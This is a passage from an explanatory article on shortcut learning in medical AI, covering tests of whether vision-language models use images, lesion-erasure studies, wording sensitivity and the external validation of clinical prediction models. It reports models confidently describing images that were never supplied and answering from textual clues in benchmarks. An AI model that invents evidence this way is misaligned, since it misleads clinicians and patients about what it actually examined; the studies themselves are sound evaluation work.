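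Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose of the alert and how much harm a missed case does. A hospital could lower the threshold so that the model also catches the younger patient, but this would also cause more false alarms. The prior may be wrong at another hospital, as with hip fractures. A model can also give a characteristic too much weight compared with the direct signs of disease. This puts unusual patients at the most risk, such as men with breast cancer and people with dark skin who have melanoma.

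### How often researchers run these tests

Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and analysed 37 of them in detail. They concluded that most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcut learning nor report on it. Their abstract doesn't give a percentage. The ratio of 37 to 173 is little help in estimating how often ordinary diagnostic studies check for shortcuts, because the review looked specifically for papers about detecting or reducing them.

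## Do vision-language models use the image when they diagnose?

The classifiers discussed so far take in an image and return a score. A vision-language model also takes in a written question, such as "Is there a pneumothorax in this X-ray?", and answers in words. The question gives the model a second source of shortcuts. If most of the pneumothorax questions in a test are about X-rays that show one, a model can do well on them by always answering yes.

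An ordinary accuracy test can't detect whether a model uses the image. Each question comes with one fixed image, so a model that ignores the image can give the same correct answers as one that uses it. To tell the two apart, researchers have to keep the question and change the image. They have removed the image, swapped it for another patient's and, most recently, erased only the lesion.

### Removing the image

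Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, selected 175 multiple-choice questions from the New England Journal of Medicine that, according to clinicians, require the image. The text often asks little more than "What is the diagnosis?". Guessing among the options would give 20% correct answers. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the image and 37.7% without it, and three other models scored between 33.7% and 37.7% without it. (GPT-4o scored 3.4%, because it mostly refused to answer.)

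The extra correct answers seem to have come from clues in the answer options. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%, the score expected from guessing. GPT-5 may have recognised the original options from a question that was already online, or the right answer may tend to stand out among the wrong ones that question writers choose. With the image, the same replacement raised GPT-5's score to 90.9%, since irrelevant options are easy to rule out.

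Gu and colleagues also took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option the right answer. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret this as a brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers, but the result also shows that the model used the images. If GPT-5 had given the same answers regardless of the image, it would have scored at most 16.7% on the new versions, because the 83.3% of its answers that were originally right would now be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

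When an image is missing, many models describe one anyway. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without supplying the images, for example what type of fracture an X-ray showed. The models, which included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers call such a description a mirage. They also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model diagnosed diseases more often in total, including heart attacks and melanoma. So if a patient's photograph fails to upload, the model may still diagnose skin cancer.

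#### How much accuracy survives

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy, and tended to keep more on the medical benchmarks.

These percentages somewhat overstate the problem because they include lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 answered 65.5% of the questions correctly with images and 43.9% without them, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. But random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5.1 beat guessing by 45.5 percentage points with images and 23.9 without them, so it kept about half of that advantage. The figures also vary between models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.8% with images and 37.9% without them on the same benchmark, so it kept less than half of its accuracy even before correcting for guessing.

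The researchers then trained a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a very large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The language model was released a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the answers in advance. It must have learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers were written, which would be useless for diagnosing a patient.

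This result shows that the benchmark is weak, but not that the other models ignore images. A model that can answer from the text alone may still rely on the image when there is one, just as a radiologist who could guess a diagnosis from the referral letter may still make it from the X-ray. Asadi and colleagues accept this and do not claim that models never use images.

To get a fairer test, the researchers removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without its image, which left about a quarter of the questions. With images, GPT-5.1 got 41.1% of the remaining MedXpertQA-MM questions right, about twice the 20% expected from guessing, so it was probably using the images. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark that also has five options per question, it got only 15.4%. The filter lowers these scores because it removes easy questions along with those that can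 be answered from the text alone.

#### Guessing and imagining

GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked the question without mentioning the missing image. They suggest that the model picks up hidden patterns in a benchmark only when it behaves as if it had an image. But they did not examine its internal workings, and an instruction to guess may just make its answers more cautious. Benchmark developers often ask a model to guess so that they can find and remove questions that don't require the image. Given this result, that check may miss many of them.

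*Mirage Probes* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can answer without an image. It can make up an image and base its answer on that, or it can answer directly from biases in the text. The two may look alike to a user, because a model that used a clue in the text can still justify its answer by describing an image. Such a description therefore isn't good evidence that the model used the image.

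### Exchanging the X-ray

Another weakness of testing models by removing the image is that the result depends on what a model answers by default. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, replaced X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Three models that otherwise used the X-ray then said "no" whenever they answered a question about whether a finding was present. Their accuracy was therefore the share of those questions for which "no" was correct, so it is little evidence of how they use a real X-ray.

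The team's main test therefore replaced each X-ray with another patient's. They tested eight systems that their developers have released for anyone to run, using 1,852 yes-or-no questions about whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding. For comparison, two systems received only the question. The other six answered each question three times, once with the original X-ray, once with one that had the same label (the finding was again present, or again absent) and once with one that had the opposite label.

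They calculated two rates, both based only on the questions that a system had answered correctly with the original X-ray. The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the percentage of these answers that stayed the same with the same-label X-ray. The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the percentage that changed with the opposite-label X-ray. An ideal system would score 100 on both. The researchers combine them into the swap specificity premium (SSP):

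SSP = OFR − (100 − UAR)

The part in brackets is the percentage of answers that changed although the label had not. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, kept 74.3% of its correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one with the same label, so it changed 25.7%. It changed 48.4% when the new X-ray had the opposite label. Its SSP is 48.4 − 25.7 = 22.7. A system scores 0 if it ignores the image or if it changes its answers equally often whether or not the label has changed.

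| System | UAR | OFR | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier that receives only the image | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medicine, answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small changed some of its answers, but about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed. The other three systems in the table and Gemma-4-26B used the image, but all four still repeated about half of their initially correct answers when a different X-ray showed the opposite. Every system stayed in the same category when the researchers repeated the test on X-rays from a second American hospital.

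A positive SSP shows that a system uses the image, but not that it uses signs of the disease. Another patient's X-ray also differs in the devices it shows and the way the technician took it. If a model stops reporting a pneumothorax after the swap, it could be because the new X-ray shows no chest drain.

#### Covering the finding

To learn more about which part of the image mattered, Lotfinia and colleagues placed a black rectangle over the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. They did this for 452 marked regions, some of which were on the same X-ray. The three vision-language models that used the image changed only 17.5% to 33.5% of their correct answers when the marked region was covered, and 9.6% to 15.3% when the rectangle covered an area of the same size elsewhere in the chest.

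A model that keeps its answer when the marked region is covered may still be using legitimate evidence, because the rectangles often left some of the evidence visible. When two radiologists judged a sample of 120 marked regions, one rated only 58 as accurately covering the main location of the finding, and the other only 47. Two radiologists also read 100 of these cases with the region covered and kept most of their own correct answers, with one changing 38.4% of them and the other 13.3%.

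The models' confidence didn't help identify the answers that depended on the marked region. Gemma-4-26B, for instance, gave an average probability of 97.9% to correct answers that changed when the region was covered and 99.7% to those that didn't.

#### A language model and three radiologists

MedGemma-27B was one of the two systems to which Lotfinia and colleagues gave only the questions. It scored 55.3% on the full set of 2,548 questions, which included some about sentences from radiology reports, ahead of LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small (46.6%). On the 452 questions for which the finding was always present, answering yes every time would have scored 100%, and MedGemma-27B scored 91.8% because it nearly always answered yes.

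A fairer measure is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. On the questions that required the image, MedGemma-27B scored 53.0% without images, while Gemma-4-26B, the best vision-language model, scored 63.4%. Having the X-ray therefore improved the best model's score by about 10 percentage points.

Two radiologists then read 200 cases, half of which showed the finding in question, and scored 86.0% and 82.0%. The systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. Their main weakness was false alarms. The four systems that used the image reported the finding on 40% to 49% of the X-rays that did not show it. On another 80 cases, all showing the finding, three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%, while LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by always answering yes.

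The comparison favours the radiologists somewhat, because they viewed the X-rays at 512 by 512 pixels, while the systems received them at 224 by 224. The study included none of the leading commercial models, so it can't show how well those models use an X-ray.

#### Similar images with different answers

In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested small models by replacing each image with a very similar one that had a different correct answer. This lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. The gap is partly due to the models' low accuracy on medical questions. The basic 7-billion-parameter model got 56.5% right on four medical benchmarks with real images and 43.5% with blank ones, so its score had much less room to fall.

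A related comparison suggests how a model can learn to answer from the text. Developers had trained one version of this model further on about 23,000 medical questions with images, rewarding it for correct answers. Its accuracy rose only from 56.5% to 58.8% with images, but from 34.5% to 54.8% without them. The test had only 400 questions, but the pattern makes sense, because a reward that depends only on the answer is the same whether the model used a clue in the question or a sign in the image.

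### Erasing only the lesion

Swapping one X-ray for another changes everything in the image. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) came closer to a strict test of reliance by erasing only lesions, such as polyps and tumours, and keeping the rest of the image and the question the same. They used inpainting, in which software fills a selected area so that it plausibly matches its surroundings.

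An edit can leave traces, and a model might answer "absent" because it detects the edit, not because the lesion has gone. The researchers therefore made a second version of each image, the control edit, in which the same software filled an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone. They say that a model "denies" the lesion if it answers "absent" or declines to decide and refers the case. The evidence sensitivity gap (ESG) is the difference between two proportions:

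ESG = (share of erased images on which the model denies the lesion) − (share of control-edited images on which it does)

An ideal model has an ESG of 1. A model has an ESG of 0 if it always gives the same answer, or if it answers "absent" whenever it detects an edit, because it treats both versions alike.

The main test had 219 images with a lesion and 288 without, from colonoscopy, X-ray, ultrasound, MRI and CT. Nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered correctly on 82.9% to 88.8% of the images with a lesion. After the researchers erased the lesion, the models still reported it on 41.1% to 61.6% of images. The table shows four of the nine models and two small models from a later experiment.

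| Model | Correct on images with the lesion | Reported the finding after erasure | Reported a finding on unedited lesion-free images | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.8% | 42.0% | 19.4% | 0.338 |
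| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.758 |

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed most of this. The nine commercial models were within 6 percentage points of each other on images with the lesion but about 20 points apart when the lesion was erased. The problem also persisted when the researchers tried other instructions, worked examples and higher image resolution on three of the models.

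The question alone did not produce these answers. When Gurram and colleagues replaced 183 of the lesion images with a plain grey picture, none of the nine models reported a finding, and all of them asked for a better image. This differs from the mirages that Asadi and colleagues found. Here, the models were newer, the instructions explicitly allowed them to ask for a better image, and they received a blank picture instead of no picture. Gurram and colleagues did not test which of these differences mattered.

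Something in the erased images therefore prompted the models to report a lesion. It could have been the organ, the surrounding tissue, remnants of the lesion, or an instrument, which would be a care-process signal like a chest drain. The models might also have mistaken the filled area for a lesion. The control edit can't rule this out, because a model that reports a lesion in the control image may be responding to the real one. Making the same edit on a lesion-free image would be a better check.

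#### Was the lesion really gone?

The most serious objection is that the software may not have removed all the evidence. A brain tumour can push nearby tissue aside, and a breast mass can cast a shadow on an ultrasound image. Both signs may remain after the software erases the lesion, and a model that uses them is using clinical evidence.

Gurram and colleagues asked a radiologist and a gastroenterologist to read a sample of the images without telling them which were edited. The specialists accepted 20 of the 36 erased images as free of the finding but still reported it on the other 16. The researchers' preset standard allowed no such reports in a sample of this size, so the erasures failed. On the 16 rejected images, the models reported the finding 64.6% of the time, and some of those reports were probably correct.

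But the models also reported the finding on 43.3% of the 20 accepted images (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%). Traces of the lesion are a much less likely explanation there, since a specialist in that type of image saw none. This is the study's best evidence that the models' answers don't depend enough on the lesion, but it is still limited. It rests on 20 images and one specialist for each type of image, and the gastroenterologist is one of the paper's authors. More radiologists are reading the images. In an earlier round with two trainee doctors, the models reported the finding on 26% of the 10 erased images that both trainees had accepted (confidence interval 10% to 42%).

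Some of these reports may also be ordinary false alarms. On unedited images without a lesion, the nine models reported a finding 23.5% of the time on average. The comparison with 43.3% is loose because the lesion-free images sometimes showed other parts of the body, but it suggests that a general tendency to say yes does not fully explain the reports made after a lesion is erased. The study does not show that the models would report a lesion in half of all healthy patients, and Gurram and colleagues do not claim this.

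### Training a model on erased lesions

Gurram and colleagues then tested whether training could make a model depend more on the lesion. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small vision-language model, on images with erased lesions, images with control edits, and unedited images with and without lesions. Some of the training images were deliberately poor in quality. In the main test, the resulting model, MedScope-4B, reported the lesion as absent on 90.4% of the erased images and 14.6% of the control-edited ones, which gives an ESG of 0.758. It did about as well as the commercial models on images with the lesion.

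Since the training and test images came from the same editing process, the model may have learned to detect erasures. The researchers tested this with an early version of MedScope-4B. It reported the lesion as absent in 86.7% of images when the whole lesion was erased and 19.6% when only half was. When they pasted the original lesion back into the erased image, the rate was 7.0%, close to the 4.2% for images edited elsewhere. So the model responded mainly to the lesion. It did somewhat worse on images edited with software not used in training, which suggests that it also responded to traces of the edit.

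MedScope-4B did less well on four new datasets, where it answered correctly for only 47.6% of images with a lesion, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. It missed all 48 cases of pneumothorax, a condition that had hardly appeared in its first stage of training.

The most realistic test used 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos. Both frames in a pair came from the same video, but only one showed a polyp. The gap was again the share of polyp-free frames on which a model reported no polyp minus the share of polyp frames on which it did the same. MedScope-4B scored 0.243, the same as Qwen3.5-4B, the model it was built from. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.466 and GPT-6 Astra 0.320.

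MedScope-4B had therefore learned to answer differently on edited images without getting better at telling real polyp frames from polyp-free ones. It found the polyp in 36 of 103 frames, compared with 40 for Qwen3.5-4B. Gurram and colleagues suggest that training on erased images teaches a model not to infer a lesion from its surroundings, but teaches it nothing new about what lesions look like. They did not test this explanation.

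The result also shows that the ESG can mislead, because a model's score on edited images can more than double while its performance on real ones stays the same. A later version, trained on unedited colonoscopy frames and chest X-rays as well, scored 0.612 on pairs from a hospital that had supplied no training data. That was better than MedScope-4B's 0.422, but not clearly better than Gemini 4 Argon's 0.526.

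### Wording that should not matter

Text can contain artefacts too. Two patients with the same symptoms may describe them in different styles, and a model that gives them different advice is relying on the style. In 2025, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues tested this in *The Medium is the Message*, using cancer patients' questions and posts from a health forum. They rewrote each message in nine ways that were meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. Some rewrites added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, some made the tone more uncertain or more dramatic, and some changed or removed the patient's gender.

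Four language models, including GPT-4, then advised whether the patient should manage the problem at home, see a clinician or have further tests. All nine kinds of rewrite changed the models' advice on managing at home, by about 7% to 9% on average. Extra spaces changed it in 6.4% of cases and dramatic language in 12.9%. The models often recommended less care after the rewrites. With extra spaces, they also made about 7% more errors for women than for men. According to MIT News, the rewrites led the models to wrongly advise a higher percentage of women not to seek care.

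The result for dramatic language is less certain than the one for extra spaces, because the researchers used another language model to change the tone. It made the messages 10% to 15% longer and may have altered some medical details. A simple program inserted the spaces, so it could not have altered those details. The researchers excluded conditions such as prostate and ovarian cancer, for which gender is medically relevant.

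These models are old, but newer ones have similar problems. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max. Emotional language lowered GPT-5's score from 6.53 to 3.98, a 39% drop and the largest among the four. The models' judgement of urgency was more robust, and rewording changed it in only about 5% of cases for each model.

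Text can also outweigh an image. Gurram and colleagues cite an experiment with published medical cases in which one model's accuracy fell from 84% to 28% after researchers added a misleading case description but left the images unchanged. Some drop would be reasonable, because doctors also use the patient's history when they read an image and a false history can mislead them, but this model lost at least two thirds of the answers it had previously got right.

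## What does testing at other hospitals prove?

Testing for a shortcut by editing images or records requires access to the model and a particular cue to suspect. A more common check is to run the finished model on patients from another hospital, assuming that a shortcut learned in one place will fail in another. This check raised suspicions about Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks and many COVID-19 detectors. But a model can do worse at a new hospital for other reasons, or do well there while still relying on a shortcut.

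### Four kinds of validation

Researchers call this kind of testing validation. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) defines internal validation as testing on the same patient population that supplied the training data, for example by holding some patients back. External validation uses new patients, either from the same place at another time (temporal validation) or from another place (geographical validation). In prospective validation, researchers finalise the model, then enrol patients and record how it performs. They can do this at the original hospital or elsewhere.

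| Validation | Source of the test patients | Artefacts likely to be unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The same collection as the training data | Nearly all |
| Temporal | The same hospital at another time | The hospital's markers, machines and habits, unless it has changed them |
| Geographical | Another hospital | Habits of treatment and testing that both hospitals share |
| Prospective | Patients enrolled after the model is fixed | Those present wherever the study takes place |

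Prospective studies make it harder to select convenient cases afterwards, and they let researchers set performance targets in advance. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports three such studies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its sensitivity was 92% to 93% and its specificity 89% to 94%, even though the second and third studies used a handheld camera. For the first study, the researchers had set targets of 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity.

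### How much performance usually falls

The standard figures for medical images come from *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022), which compared the internal and external results of 86 algorithms. Performance fell for 81% of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at least 0.05 for 49% and by at least 0.10 for 24%. No characteristic of the studies explained which algorithms' performance fell the most. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of papers from 2015 to 2019, found an average fall of 6% in 77 studies, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

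Newer reviews show a similar pattern. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) found a median fall in AUC of about 0.03, but only six studies met its criteria. One of them tested a detector of neck fractures on older trauma patients. The detector's sensitivity hardly changed, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. The test included only 50 patients without a fracture, so the size of that fall is uncertain.

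*Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues, 2026), a larger review, combined the results of 44 studies. Average sensitivity was 94% on internal test sets and 85% on external ones, while specificity was almost the same on both. The two averages come mostly from different algorithms, so the gap doesn't measure how far any one algorithm's sensitivity fell. Sensitivity was 77% for commercial products and 88% for other systems. The commercial products with separate results were all for spinal fractures, which were the hardest to detect, so this difference doesn't show that commercial products are worse.

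Comparing products on the same scans avoids that problem. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) ran three products that detect bleeding in the skull on 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm hospital. All three had regulatory clearance in Europe and the United States. Their sensitivities were 61.4%, 63.6% and 90.3%, and differences between patients can't explain that gap. The weakest product often mistook normal anatomy for blood, particularly the falx, a fold of membrane between the two halves of the brain. This is a serious fault, but the falx isn't an artefact, so a product can perform poorly at a new hospital for reasons other than shortcuts.

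The average fall in performance is also a poor guide to how a system will perform at the next hospital. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, a review from September 2026, found an average sensitivity of 92% in studies with only internal validation and 90% in those with external validation. But the 95% prediction interval for external validation, the range expected to contain a new study's result, was 32% to 99%.

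Results for Parkinson's disease vary almost as much. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a brain-scan model had an accuracy of 96.4% internally and 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu, India. A voice model's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on outside recordings. A handwriting model with a balanced accuracy of about 82% scored between 38% and 65% on a language it had not been trained on.

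### A fall does not prove a shortcut

Suppose a model detects a pneumothorax only from the visible edge of the collapsed lung, which is a valid sign. It finds 90% of large pneumothoraces and 40% of small ones, wherever it is used. Two hospitals each test it on 100 patients with the condition.

| | Large ones found | Small ones found | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma centre | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80% |
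| Walk-in clinic | 18 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 50% |

Sensitivity falls by 30 percentage points because the clinic sees milder cases. The model uses the same sign in both places and is equally good at finding a pneumothorax of a given size. If a study reported only the overall figures, readers could easily mistake the drop for a shortcut that had failed.

The selection of patients can also make a model look more accurate than it is. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* included only patients who had had a CT scan as well as an X-ray, because the researchers used the CT to establish the diagnosis. They acknowledge that this probably gave them more severe cases than a hospital would normally see. In *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, Pearson quotes a description of an external set of breast ultrasound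 images as "very straightforward examples". A model could do as well on such a set as on its own test images and still be worse at diagnosing ordinary patients.

Researchers can sometimes estimate how much of a fall in performance is due to the mix of patients. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in the data used to develop them to 0.64 in external data. The external data came from clinical trials, which tend to enrol similar patients, who are harder to rank by risk. Adjusting for this raised the external AUC to 0.68, so about a third of the fall was due to the mix of patients. Shortcuts could explain some of the rest, but so could ordinary overfitting or differences in how staff took measurements.

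A model trained on rough blood pressure readings can perform worse at a hospital that measures more carefully, because the weight it gives the readings may be wrong there. The standard for a correct answer can also differ. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* paired X-rays with CT scans and found that only 55.4% of the abnormalities confirmed on CT were visible on the X-ray. A tool that found 80% of the visible abnormalities and none of the others would have a sensitivity of 80% if researchers counted only the visible ones, and 44% if they counted all those confirmed on CT.

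A change in how common a disease is affects a model's performance differently from a change in its severity. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) argues that the effect of such changes depends on whether the model's inputs are consequences or causes of the outcome. In diagnosis they are usually consequences, as when a collapsed lung produces a visible edge on an X-ray. If the disease becomes rarer but looks the same in those who have it, the AUC stays the same and the calibration changes. In prognosis the inputs are often causes, such as age. If a hospital's patients have a different range of ages, the AUC can change, but the calibration stays the same because the risk at each age does.

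If a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and 20% of a hospital's patients have the disease, then 80% of the patients it flags are ill. At a second hospital, where only 5% have the disease, 46% of flagged patients are ill. A model that gives every flagged patient an 80% risk at both hospitals is badly calibrated at the second, even if it relies only on clinical evidence such as the edge of the lung.

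### A good result does not prove valid evidence

Testing a model at a second hospital can expose reliance on a cue only if the cue, or its link to the disease, differs between the two hospitals. Such a test could expose reliance on a side marker whose style is specific to one hospital, but it may miss reliance on chest drains, which are a standard treatment and appear on X-rays almost everywhere.

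DeGrave and colleagues made this argument about their COVID-19 detectors. They showed that networks could still recognise a patient's sex on X-rays from the other dataset, and whether the beam had passed through the chest from front to back or from back to front. If infected patients at both hospitals are more often men, or more often too ill to stand for the usual back-to-front view, a detector can use sex or beam direction to predict infection at both. Its external AUC would then partly reflect those cues rather than signs of COVID-19 in the lungs.

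The chest-drain detector from the earlier table would have an AUC of 0.875 at any hospital that treated the same share of its patients before the X-ray. Tests at ten such hospitals would all look reassuring, but the detector would still miss every untreated patient in the emergency department. In that table, 80% of pneumothorax cases have a drain, which is realistic. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* gives the same figure for a widely used public collection of images.

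Two hospitals can have the same test-ordering habits. If doctors at both order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, a model that relies on whether the test was ordered will do well at both. A model can also have a good AUC on external data and still be poorly calibrated, and Delphi-2M's good performance in Denmark did not rule this out.

A second hospital is therefore most informative when its practices differ from the first's. A sepsis model could be tried at a hospital that tests everyone on arrival, and a pneumothorax model in a department that X-rays patients before treating them. Adding more hospitals with the same practices makes the estimate of performance more precise but reveals little about what the model relies on.

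### Estimating the fall without a second hospital

External data are often hard to get. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) tried to predict external performance from the original data alone. They used 13 datasets covering 207,487 patients, including X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings (ECGs), lung sounds and hospital discharge summaries.

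Their method begins by shuffling each input. An X-ray keeps the same pixels but in random positions, and a discharge summary keeps the same letters in random order. No doctor could diagnose anything from the result. The overall mix of light and dark pixels survives, however, and it can depend on the scanner and its settings. The researchers train a new model on the shuffled data, and treat any performance above chance as the contribution of shortcuts. They then subtract this from the ordinary result:

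estimated external AUC = internal AUC − AUC on shuffled data + 0.5

The 0.5 makes the estimate equal the internal AUC when a model has learned nothing from the shuffled data and so scores 0.5. The table shows five of the comparisons, with estimates calculated from unrounded values.

| Training data and external data | Internal AUC | AUC on shuffled data | Estimated external AUC | Observed external AUC |
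|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston to Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, Stanford to Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays, public collection to Toronto | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Discharge summaries, Boston to Toronto | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| ECGs, Germany to Russia | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

On average across all the datasets, the internal AUC was 0.20 higher than the external AUC, while the estimate was 0.04 lower. Models trained on shuffled data had an average AUC of only 0.52 on shuffled data from the second hospital. Most of what they had learned was evidently specific to the first hospital, which supports treating it as a shortcut.

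Pooling data did not solve the problem. A model trained on shuffled X-rays from both Boston and Stanford still had an AUC of 0.61. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to recognise each hospital and apply that hospital's shortcuts.

Some of the estimates behind the average were poor. The AUC of the model trained on Stanford X-rays fell by only 0.02 in Boston, so its internal AUC predicted its performance there better than the corrected AUC did. The ECG estimate was far too low, probably because shuffling had left a real sign of disease in the data. One of the two diagnoses was thickened heart muscle, which often produces taller waves, and shuffling moves the points of a wave without changing their height. Ong Ly and colleagues acknowledge that some reproducible medical signal can survive shuffling.

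The method can also err in the opposite direction, because shuffling destroys any shortcut that depends on shape or position. It would miss a marker whose style differs between hospitals if the difference doesn't change the image's mix of light and dark. The formula also assumes that the ordinary model gains as much from the cues that survive shuffling as a model trained only on those cues. A high AUC on shuffled data shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the ordinary model relies on it. The method is useful as an early warning, particularly for a dataset like the COVID-19 collection, but it can't replace a test on real patients at other hospitals.

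### More external validation, or local validation instead?

Many reviewers want more external validation. Suleman and colleagues would make it mandatory and have it done on diverse groups of patients. But half of the studies in Husarek and colleagues' review lacked it, as did 20 of the 29 in the lupus review.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, think external validation is the wrong goal. Companies sell models to hospitals with very different patients and procedures, and a good result on a few available datasets doesn't show whether a model will work at a particular hospital. They propose that each hospital test the model on its own patients before using it, and repeat the test regularly. The hospital would first test the model on past records, then run it in silent mode, in which it scores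 current patients but clinicians don't see the scores. The hospital could also use the data from this silent phase to adjust the model.

Their argument is strongest for models that use care-process signals, which they call operational inputs. They write that such a model "will not (and perhaps should not) generalize" to every hospital. They would be suspicious of a model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients and care differ so much between those cities. Epic's decision to let hospitals retrain its sepsis model fits this view. Once every hospital has its own version, testing one version elsewhere provides little evidence about how well the others work.

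Van Calster and colleagues agree that a single external test proves little. Patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time, so they think no model is ever simply "validated". *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* also warns that people may mistake the word for a sign of approval. Van Calster and colleagues question journals that require an external validation in every paper about a new model, because researchers may report only the setting where the model did well. But they conclude that promising models need more external validation, in many places, to measure how much performance varies, and they recommend a local test before a hospital starts using a model.

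So the two groups mainly disagree about whether local testing can replace testing at other hospitals. It can't do so for detecting shortcuts, because a hospital's own records contain its own artefacts, and a model that relies on those artefacts will pass. The drain detector, for example, would pass a local test on archived X-rays every year. Retraining a model on the hospital's records may also strengthen the shortcut.

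Silent mode is a better check if the model scores patients when clinicians would use it. In the emergency department, the drain detector would flag nobody, and the hospital would notice when it compared the scores with the final diagnoses. Repeated testing would also show when a cue stopped being predictive, for instance because doctors had started ordering lactate tests for other reasons.

Local validation also needs more patients than many hospitals have. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller group, usually the patients with the disease. The large emergency hospital in Järlevi and colleagues' study took five months to collect 176 cases of bleeding from head scans. A small hospital might need years, by which time its scanners or patients could have changed, so it would have to rely partly on results from elsewhere.

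Both sides mostly discuss accuracy, which is only part of what a hospital wants to know. *Adaptive validation strategies for real-world clinical artificial intelligence* (2025) argues that technical measures often fail to predict how a tool will affect patient care, and that studies should be designed to suit the tool.

### What a validation study should contain

A study can test for shortcuts only if it reports results separately for patients with and without the suspected cue. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* did this for CheXNet, a well-known network for chest X-rays. CheXNet performed poorly on pneumothoraces of every size when there was no chest tube, and its performance rose notably as the share of cases with a tube increased. Grouping the cases by size matters because otherwise severity could explain the difference.

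Testing such subgroups requires large studies. If 80% of patients with a pneumothorax have a drain, a study needs about 500 cases to include 100 without one. Researchers can reduce the total by seeking out cases without a drain, as long as they don't present the overall figures as typical of a hospital.

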